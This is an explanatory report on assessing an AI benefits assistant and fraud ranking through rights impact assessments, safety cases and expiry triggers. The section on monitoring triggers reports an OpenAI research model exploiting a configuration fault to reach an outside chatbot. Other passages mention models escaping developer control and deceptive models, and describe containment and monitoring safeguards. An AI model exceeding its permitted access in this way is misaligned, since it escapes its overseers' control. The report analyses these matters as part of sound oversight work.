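| Monitoring | Update when facts change | Monitor results and update | Repeat the review | Review and repeat | Yes, after launch | Track whether measures work |

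The instruments that bind an organisation cover workers, suppliers and the environment least. An office could comply fully with Article 27 without learning anything about the labelling contractor. The OECD guidance is the best single source of headings for the supply chain, while Article 27 better covers what happens inside the office. Using both would leave fewer gaps than either alone, but neither includes methods for measurement.

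Unlike the other assessments, Canada's produces a score. Officials answer questions about the project, the algorithm, the data and the decision's possible effects, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements on things like human involvement and outside review. Officials publish the results, so outsiders can challenge them.

If an institution earns at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards, the method deducts 15% from the system's raw impact score. A system that scores 80% of the maximum impact would fall to 68% and drop from the highest impact level to the one below. The deduction is the same whether or not the safeguards address the most serious harm. A benefits office could earn points for consulting its lawyers and documenting its data even if it had no quick way to repay a family whose benefits it wrongly suspended.

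### State laws on frontier AI in the United States

The best-known AI safety laws in the United States may have little bearing on an assessment of a benefits office's AI system. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models, and large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

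New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also centre on severe harms from frontier models. They address dangers that Article 27 was not written for and that a city office could not investigate. But if the ranking wrongly stopped 100 payments of $1,000 every month, households would lose $1.2 million a year. That is less than an eight-hundredth of California's threshold, and the losses would not come from one incident. The office therefore learns nothing about wrongful suspensions from a developer's statement that it complies with these laws.

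### Rating one right at a time

Article 27 requires a description of the risks but no particular way of judging how large they are. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, offers one method in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), an expert note for researchers who apply for EU funding for projects that use AI. The Commission published the note in May 2026. It is meant to be consistent with the Act but is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the note's web sources date from early 2024 and that the note doesn't mention the 2026 amendments.

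The assessor rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, gives the fullest account of the steps:

1. *Likelihood* combines the probability of harm with exposure, the share of the relevant people it could reach.
2. *Severity* combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it.
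3. Likelihood and severity together give the overall risk to that right.
4. The assessor chooses measures to reduce the risk and then rates it again.

DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which joins the method to a data-protection assessment, has a separate table for each of these ratings.

The Charter recognises a right to social and housing assistance for people without sufficient resources. In the hazard analysis, caseworkers accepted 200 of the month's 600 fraud flags without reading the files, and half of the flags were on honest claims. For simplicity, this example assumes the office takes the higher rating of each pair instead of using the method's tables.

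| Rating | At launch | After changes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Very high: it happens about 100 times a month | Medium: staff read every flagged file but still make mistakes |
| Exposure | Medium: a third of the honest claimants whom the ranking flags | Low |
| **Likelihood** | **Very high** | **Medium** |
| Gravity | High: a household loses its rent money | Medium: the office restores the money before rent is due |
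| Effort to overcome | Very high: an appeal takes two months, and a family may lose its home | Medium: one telephone call starts a review |
| **Severity** | **Very high** | **Medium** |
| **Overall risk** | **Very high** | **Medium** |

The changes, which come from the hazard analysis, are to raise no more flags than staff can read and to make repayments the same day. The ratings in the last column are predictions, so the office has to check them against its records after launch.

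The method leaves room for judgement in rating exposure, because the assessor chooses which group to calculate the percentage from. The 100 claimants are a third of the 300 honest people flagged each month. If the office pays 20,000 households, they are only 0.5% of that total, and exposure looks low even before any changes. Both figures are correct, so the assessor should state which group the percentage refers to and use the same group for both ratings.

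Mantelero does not allow a good result for one right to offset a bad result for another. Suppose the office rated the risk to social assistance as 4 out of 4, and the risks to privacy and free expression as 1 each. The average would be 2, or "medium", and a manager who saw only the average might approve the launch. Mantelero criticises the scoring in Canada's assessment for similar reasons. A city that needs to compare 50 projects could sort them by their worst-rated right instead of by a combined score.

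Combining likelihood and severity can also hide a rare but severe harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act defines risk as a combination of the two, yet bans some practices because the harm would be severe, even if it is improbable. The paper argues for putting severity first while still balancing risks against a system's purpose. In the benefits office, assessors would ask whether a mistake could cause a family to lose its home before asking how often that might happen.

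Ratings such as "high" are no more objective than numbers, and two assessors may disagree about them. The written reason beside each rating is more useful than the rating, because a claimants' group can dispute it. Rating the impact on each right also works poorly for harms spread thinly over many people, such as a general loss of trust in the benefits system. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, recommends that assessments also cover collective and societal harms.

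### Whether assessments change decisions

No Article 27 assessment has yet been compulsory, so the limited evidence comes from similar exercises. The Catalan data-protection authority tried an earlier version of Mantelero's method on four real cases. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Mantelero's university said these cases showed that organisations could avoid long checklists. This finding concerns convenience and comes from people who helped to create the method, and it doesn't show that any of the four organisations did anything differently as a result.

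Data-protection assessments are supposed to consider all of people's rights and freedoms, but Mantelero found that in practice they cover rights other than data protection only to a limited extent. Similarly, the EU's rights agency, FRA, reports in *Companies must live up to their human rights, climate and environmental responsibilities* (2026) that many firms still handle environmental and human-rights risks separately, or do not address them at all.

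Organisations may also publish no assessment. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The other 373 may have been complying with the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether their software is covered, and an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the rule. Article 27 leaves less room for this because a public body has to notify an authority, but it still depends on the office recognising that its ranking is high-risk.

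Two cases suggest that outside scrutiny can make a difference. Sama made or promised changes after Fairwork's audit, and a health analysis influenced the debate over the abandoned power-plant expansion in Fluvanna County. Outsiders produced and published both assessments, whereas under Article 27 a deployer writes its own. Two cases are also too few to show how often scrutiny works, and people tend to hear about the successes.

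Critics fear that rights assessments will become paperwork. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer federation, argues that they should provoke debate, involve affected people, be public and be able to halt a deployment. Article 27 guarantees little of this. It does not require the office to consult claimants or set a level of risk at which the office must stop. The Act separately requires public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems and include a summary of the assessment's findings, but the summary may leave out the reasoning that a claimant would want to challenge.

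Defenders of a standard form can argue that small offices would otherwise pay consultants to invent one, and that authorities can compare answers more easily if everyone answers the same questions. Even a poor assessment gives a court or journalist a record of what the office knew. These are good reasons to have a form, but they don't show that people will think carefully while filling it in. The Catalan authority has turned its method into free software that recalculates the remaining risk after each safeguard, and it warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. If an office underestimates the probability of wrongful suspension, the software will understate the remaining risk.

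*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is one attempt to improve on checklists. It has five phases and is designed mainly for public authorities. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* recommends that organisations consider alternatives and exit options before launch, then track errors, discriminatory outcomes, workload, resource use, security incidents and complaints. It also argues that regulators, workers' representatives and affected communities need enough information to test whether the safeguards work.

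Researchers could learn much more once notifications begin. If deployers recorded their plans before and after each assessment, national authorities could count how many added a safeguard, postponed a launch or abandoned a system. The count would overstate the assessments' effect, since some deployers would have made those changes anyway, but a count near zero would strongly support the critics.

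The benefits office can make its assessment harder to ignore by deciding in advance what would stop the launch. City councillors could vote that the ranking will not start while the risk to any right remains high or very high, and publish that rule before anyone fills in the form. Managers would then have to defend a "medium" rating in public or delay the project.

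## Judging whether the evidence supports a claim of safety

The benefits office now has test scores, hazard tables, suppliers' replies and a rights assessment, and somebody must decide whether they justify switching the assistant on. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases for decisions like this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, with evidence behind each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Usually the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator makes the decision. Everyone treats the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

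### The four parts of a safety case

The *objective* is the outcome the system has to achieve, and the *evidence* is whatever supports the claim that it does. The *argument* is the reasoning for why that evidence is relevant and sufficient. The *scope* is the set of conditions under which the argument holds.

The objective has to be an outcome. "The vendor followed the testing standard" describes a process, and it could be true even if families were losing their rent money.

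Each part changes when the case covers the whole service instead of the model.

| Part | Case for the model | Case for the whole service |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | At most 1% of answers are wrong | Honest households get their money before rent is due, and no outsider bears a serious cost without compensation |
| Argument | The test questions resemble real ones, so the score predicts performance | Every hazard has a safeguard, staff have the time and authority to use it, and a second safeguard protects the household if the first fails |
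| Evidence | Benchmark results | Payment dates, staffing, appeals, contracts, permits and interviews as well |
| Scope | One version of the model, answering in English | This office, with its present workload, staff and suppliers, for one year |

The hardest part of widening a safety case from the model to the whole service is that assumptions become claims that need evidence. For example, if the case for the model assumes that a caseworker will read each flagged file, the case for the service needs evidence that this happens.

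### Matching claims to evidence

A benchmark score supports only the first claim in the next table. The table's last column lists what engineers call defeaters, findings that would undermine a claim.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Who holds it | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers benefits questions correctly | Tests of the exact version on typical questions | Vendor and office | Many more errors in one of the claimants' languages |
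| Claimants who use the chat meet their deadlines | Case records and follow-up calls | Office and claimants | They miss more deadlines than similar people who telephone |
| Caseworkers judge flagged files for themselves | Time spent on each file, second readings and confidential interviews | Office and caseworkers | Staff close files faster than anyone could read them |
| Honest households get their money before rent is due | Payment dates and a check of suspended claims | Office and claimants | More late payments than the agreed limit |
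| The ranking does not delay paper applications | Payment times in districts with and without it | Office | Delays grow only where the ranking runs |
| No supplier's change reaches claimants untested | Version records and repeated tests | Vendor and developer | An unannounced update |
| The data centre does no serious harm to its neighbours | Permits, emissions tests and night-time noise readings | Operator, regulator and residents | Turbines that appear in no permit |
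| Data workers have fair pay and protection | Payslips, contracts and interviews away from work | Contractors and workers | A subcontractor that nobody listed |
| The people who bear the costs have fair treatment | Gains and losses for each group, and the group's own view | Every affected group | A group that loses heavily, gains nothing and had no say |

The office should write down which results would undermine the safety claim before it collects the evidence. Otherwise a manager who wants to launch can explain away each bad result as it arrives.

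The claims also need different kinds of argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based and normative arguments. The claim in the last row of the table needs a normative argument, one about what is fair, because no measurement can settle that claim.

Comparative arguments are popular for AI because there is often no agreed right answer to test against. The office might argue that the ranking causes no more wrongful suspensions than caseworkers did without it. But Lee and colleagues point out that the older human or automated system often had no formal safety assessment either. If caseworkers used to suspend 150 honest claimants a month and the ranking leads to 100, the office has shown an improvement, but not that 100 is acceptable.

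The office cannot get much of the evidence about the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model, which they could build into their own, but that frontier developers do not provide one. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. Their findings could help the office judge the model, but would not show whether caseworkers read the files.

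### When the evidence disagrees

Suppose the office's log shows that caseworkers opened all 600 flagged files last month, but three out of five caseworkers tell the assessor in confidence that they do not read them all. The assessor should check whether the two accounts conflict before deciding which to believe. Here they can both be true, because opening a file takes a second but reading one properly takes 30 minutes, and the caseworkers had only 200 hours, or 20 minutes per file.

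Precise measurements often measure something other than what was intended. Kroll and colleagues describe a US healthcare model that used the cost of patients' past care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spent far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were worried about bias.

If a conflict remains, the assessor can ask how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were false than if it were true:

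- new odds that the claim is false = old odds × (chance of the evidence if it is false ÷ chance of the evidence if it is true)

Suppose an assessor starts with even odds on the claim that caseworkers read every file. The log shows that they opened every file. Staff who read everything would certainly do so, but staff who skip some files might still open them all, perhaps 80% of the time, because managers can see the log. The log therefore lowers the odds that the claim is false only from 1 to 0.8. Confidential admissions of skipping might have a 60% chance of occurring if skipping were common and a 5% chance if it were not. They multiply the odds by 12, to 9.6, so the probability that the claim is false is about 91%.

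These percentages are guesses, and accounts from three caseworkers who have discussed the matter are weaker evidence than three independent accounts. But the calculation shows why a complete-looking log should barely change the assessor's mind. A better test would be to check how long each file stayed open and have a second caseworker decide 50 of the same cases without knowing the first decision.

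Testimony and individual case records can show what happened to one person, but not how often it happens. But organisations tend to give testimony too little weight. Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. People ignored or discounted reports of incidents because they were confident in the machine's design.

Models are sometimes the only evidence available, since nobody can measure next year's telephone queue or identify which deaths one data centre caused. The assessor can still check part of a model against measurements. In Southaven, a model estimated deaths and satellites measured nitrogen dioxide. The measurements could not confirm the number of deaths, but finding no extra nitrogen dioxide would have cast serious doubt on the estimate.

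Averaging conflicting results is usually a mistake. If one study finds that people who apply on paper wait two days longer and another finds no delay, the average of one day may be wrong for every applicant. Barrett and colleagues want the writers of a safety case to compare the case with outside sources and explain any disagreement. If the possible harm is severe and the disagreement persists, the disagreement should count against the claim, because the people who want to launch the system must show that it is safe. If the harm is minor, such as a slow web page, the office can launch the system and monitor it.

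### Adding benefit, choice and fairness

A conventional safety case is about avoiding harm. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, keep its structure but change the main claim to one about whether using the system would be ethically acceptable. They call the pattern PRAISE, and illustrate it with an imaginary robo-taxi service. Four principles from medical ethics become claims that the developer or operator has to support. The office's case might look like this:

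- **Benefit:** people affected by the assistant gain from it. Claimants with simple questions get faster answers.
- **Avoiding unjustified harm:** the office has removed or reduced the serious hazards. It has not, as long as honest claimants lose payments because nobody read their files.
- **Human autonomy:** people can act for their own reasons. Someone who applied on paper cannot contest a ranking without knowing that it exists.
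- **Justice:** the distribution of benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy is fair. The advice charity loses 400 hours a month and gains nothing.

Transparency supports all four, because nobody can challenge an argument without seeing it. Porter and colleagues provide the template but want affected people to help fill it in and check it, which may also change the template.

By their standard, the use of a system is acceptable if no affected group could reasonably object to it. They acknowledge that this is stricter than much proposed regulation. The standard depends on what counts as a reasonable objection. A person committing fraud will object to any fraud check, but has no good reason that others must accept. An honest family has a very good reason to object to a suspension that the office could easily have avoided. One way to judge an objection is therefore to ask what burdens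 the alternative would impose, and on whom.

Porter and colleagues phrase the principles in terms of the *use* of a system, so a strict reader could leave out people harmed while it was being built, such as data labellers. An office that adopts the pattern should state that "affected" includes them.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. An integrated argument connects the technical claims to the social and ethical ones, so that readers can trace the links between them. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, including paying attention to context and putting more effort where the risk is greater. The University of York's guidance page, *The BIG Argument*, recommends the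 approach for frontier and general-purpose models as well as autonomous systems.

For the benefits office, the model's test results would support a claim about the assistant's answers. That claim would support another about the safety of the service, which would be one part of an argument that the city is treating people acceptably. Even a perfect test score could not make up for a missing claim higher in the argument.

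### What frontier developers' safety cases cover

Frontier developers use the same term for a much narrower argument. Buhl and colleagues restrict their proposal to catastrophic risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths. In their illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in 10 million per year. They support this with an *inability* argument, in which experts identify the capabilities a model would need to cause such an event and tests show that it lacks them.

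An inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause harm, makes sense for biological weapons but not for the fraud ranking. The ranking needs no advanced capability to hurt someone, because a busy caseworker may act on a badly sorted list.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this kind of safety case from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. They mainly object that it usually addresses whether a finished model is safe to release, when a safety case should begin with the design and continue until the system's retirement. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, and bird-strike tests provide only part of the evidence. They also object to arguments that cite a test result for a claim without explaining why the result supports it.

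The second complaint is right, and the benefits office could make the same mistake by citing a benchmark score as evidence that claimants get good advice. The first needs qualification. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, so developers can't make some claims until then. They can still record why they chose their training data and methods.

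OpenAI has since moved towards covering more of a model's life cycle. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

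OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards at three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. The summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) lists four layers of protection: aligning the model with its developers' intentions, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

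This answers part of the criticism about timing, but the range of harms remains narrow. The document's sections cover containment, misalignment, misuse and incidents, with none on data workers, electricity or a data centre's neighbours. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, defines "systemic" as catastrophic risk under California's law and systemic risk under the EU AI Act. A buyer could easily mistake this for the broad effects on society that Weidinger and colleagues call systemic.

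Feakins and colleagues would not fill this gap either, since their case study concerns deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction. Starting a safety case earlier does not by itself bring more people into it. Ibrahim Habli is an author of all three works from the York tradition, so they are not independent endorsements of the broader approach.

### A case with sound parts that fails as a whole

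The vendor could support all of these claims about the benefits assistant:

1. The model answers 99% of typical benefits questions correctly.
2. It refuses improper requests.
3. The fraud ranking wrongly flags honest claimants of different ethnic groups and sexes at similar rates.
4. A caseworker can reject any flag.

The office wants to conclude from these that for the next year, at its present workload, honest households will get their money before rent is due and no outsider will suffer serious harm without compensation.

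The conclusion does not follow. The fourth claim shows that caseworkers have the power to reject a flag, but the conclusion also depends on their having time to read the files. Each month they can read 400 of the 600 flagged files. They accept the other 200 flags unread, and about 100 of those are against honest claimants. An appeal takes two months, so if all 100 appeal, about 200 households are waiting for their money at any time. The third claim doesn't solve this problem, because the ranking can treat every group alike and still put 100 honest people a month in this position.

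The first claim is compatible with failure too, because the remaining 1% of answers still cost the charity 400 unpaid hours a month.

Other parts of the conclusion are unsupported rather than false. The vendor has not named the data centre, and nobody knows what the labellers earned. The assessor should keep the two verdicts separate, because better evidence may be enough to establish an unsupported claim, while the office would have to change the service to make a false claim true.

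Reading the 200 unread files would take 100 hours a month, a tenth of the 1,000 hours the assistant saves the office. At $30 an hour, this would cost $3,000 a month. The office would also need to offer same-day repayment for the mistakes that remain. It could then support its claim of safety with second readings of a sample of files and with payment dates for everyone whose claim it suspended.

Paying for the charity's hours would cost $12,000 a month. Together with the extra reading, that would use up the office's entire gain of $15,000, which existed partly because other people were covering these costs. The office would have to persuade the vendor to share the cost or reduce the number of wrong answers, and the charity's records would show whether it had succeeded.

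The vendor would have to provide the data centre's address, permits and noise readings. An audit of the labelling contractor, shared with other cities, could provide the remaining evidence about the suppliers.

If the suppliers refuse, the office can limit its safety claim to effects on claimants and the charity. This is honest as long as the verdict states the limit in the same sentence, as in "safe enough for claimants; effects on data workers and the data centre's neighbours unknown". The word "safe" alone would mislead many people, because they disagree about how much it should cover.

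### Objections to safety cases

**Nobody can prove an unlimited claim.** No amount of evidence could show that the assistant will never harm anyone, anywhere. This is a good reason to limit the claim to a place, a period and a rate of failure. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives a convenient rule:

- highest plausible rate after n cases without a failure ≈ 3 ÷ n

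Suppose the office now suspends 300 claims a month. It thoroughly checks one month's suspensions and finds that none left an honest household without its rent money. It can be 95% confident that the rate of such cases is below 1%, but that could still mean up to 36 households among a year's 3,600 suspensions. Ten such months would lower the limit to 0.1%, or about four households a year, if conditions had not changed.

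By the same rule, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe to support Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in 10 million per year by observation alone. This is why frontier developers argue instead that their systems are unable to cause a catastrophe.

A single case can refute a claim that a system never causes a particular harm, but no amount of evidence can confirm it. If the claim is about how often the harm occurs, one case may refute nothing, and a long record without harm gives the claim some support. Kroll and colleagues come close to saying that evidence can never confirm any claim of safety when they argue that measures at the level of the whole system can reduce risk but never "solve" it. Porter and colleagues quote a description of assurance cases as offering "defeasible reasons", meaning reasons that later evidence can overturn. A decision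 to launch a system needs good reasons of this kind, and a way to reverse the decision if they fail. A claim of safety deserves suspicion if it has survived only because nobody tried hard to refute it.

The most serious objection to safety cases is that a long document gives false assurance. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports disagreement among experts and raises a related worry that asking people to argue for safety may encourage them to look for reasons to conclude that a system is safe. Barrett and colleagues add that writers can now use AI to generate a coherent document that nobody involved understands.

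Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Practitioners have an interest in thinking so. The argument for safety cases is that explicit reasoning is at least open to challenge. If critics had only a folder of test results, they could not see the step from "caseworkers can reject a flag" to "caseworkers check every flag".

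That defence works only if there is a critic. The city should pay someone outside the project to argue that the assistant is unsafe, give that person access to staff and records, and publish their reply beside the case. A good claim to challenge would be one whose evidence comes entirely from the people who want to launch.

**Harms of different kinds cannot be added together.** There is no sensible way to convert an eviction, a labeller's trauma and a cubic metre of water into a common unit. A safety case can instead set a separate limit for each serious harm, much as the rights assessment rates each right by itself. Sometimes one option is better all round. Limiting the ranking to 400 flags would protect honest claimants but could leave about 100 fraudulent claims undetected each month. Spending 100 saved hours on reading the other files protects the claimants and finds most of the fraud,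 at a modest financial cost.

Often no option is best on every count. One version of a telephone service might use less electricity than another but keep callers waiting longer. In such cases the objection is right that no formula can settle the choice, and somebody has to choose openly and give reasons.

### Who decides, and when to reopen the case

The vendor knows the product best but earns money if the office buys it, and managers have savings targets. The assessor can estimate how many families would probably lose their rent money, but has no special authority to decide how many are too many. For a public service, that decision belongs to elected councillors, who should set the limits in public before they see the results.

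Elections do not protect everyone. Most voters never claim benefits and might accept a hardship that falls on those who do. The data centre's neighbours may live in another county and have no vote in the city. The council should therefore treat some protections as fixed, such as prompt repayment after a wrongful suspension, and should hear from each group that bears a risk. It can usefully ask, as Porter and colleagues do, whether any of these people could reasonably object. Legal limits on pollution or discrimination apply whatever the council decides.

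Councillors also need to understand what they are approving. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason from it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge it and revise it, and that they state what they do not understand and whether it matters. For example, a councillor might have to predict what happens to a family whose payment stops the evening before a public holiday. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried such tests on real decision-makers, but even an unscripted conversation would show whether councillors had read more than the summary.

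Approval should expire. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the safety case allows the model's capabilities to improve by a certain amount, and the developer has to write a new case when the model exceeds that limit. The office needs expiry triggers that match its own hazards.

| Trigger | Who would notice | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| An honest household goes without its rent money | Claimant, caseworker or charity | Pays the same day and looks for others |
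| The ranking flags more files than staff can read | Managers, from daily counts | Stops suspensions on unread files at once |
| The model changes | Vendor, or the office's weekly test questions | Returns to the old version or repeats the tests |
| The assistant gains a new function, such as submitting forms | Vendor | Keeps it off until the hazard analysis is complete |
| The data centre moves or adds turbines | Vendor, regulator or residents | Reviews the claim about neighbours |
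| A year passes | Council | Renews the approval or lets it lapse |

Lee and colleagues warn that another company may update the model without notice, so the office would ask the same few hundred test questions each week and investigate any sudden change in the answers.

A trigger also needs someone with the power to act on it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration fault to reach an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The benefits office can use a slower control, but it should name someone on every shift who may switch off the ranking without asking a manager, and it should practise switching it off.

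Organisations tend to loosen limits as they use them. Kroll and colleagues cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. She found that an organisation had grown used to warning signs that should have made it stop, which she called the "normalization of deviance". If there are more flags than staff have time to read three months in a row, managers will be tempted to raise the limit. Only the council should be able to raise it, by a public vote and after hearing from the claimants who would bear the risk.
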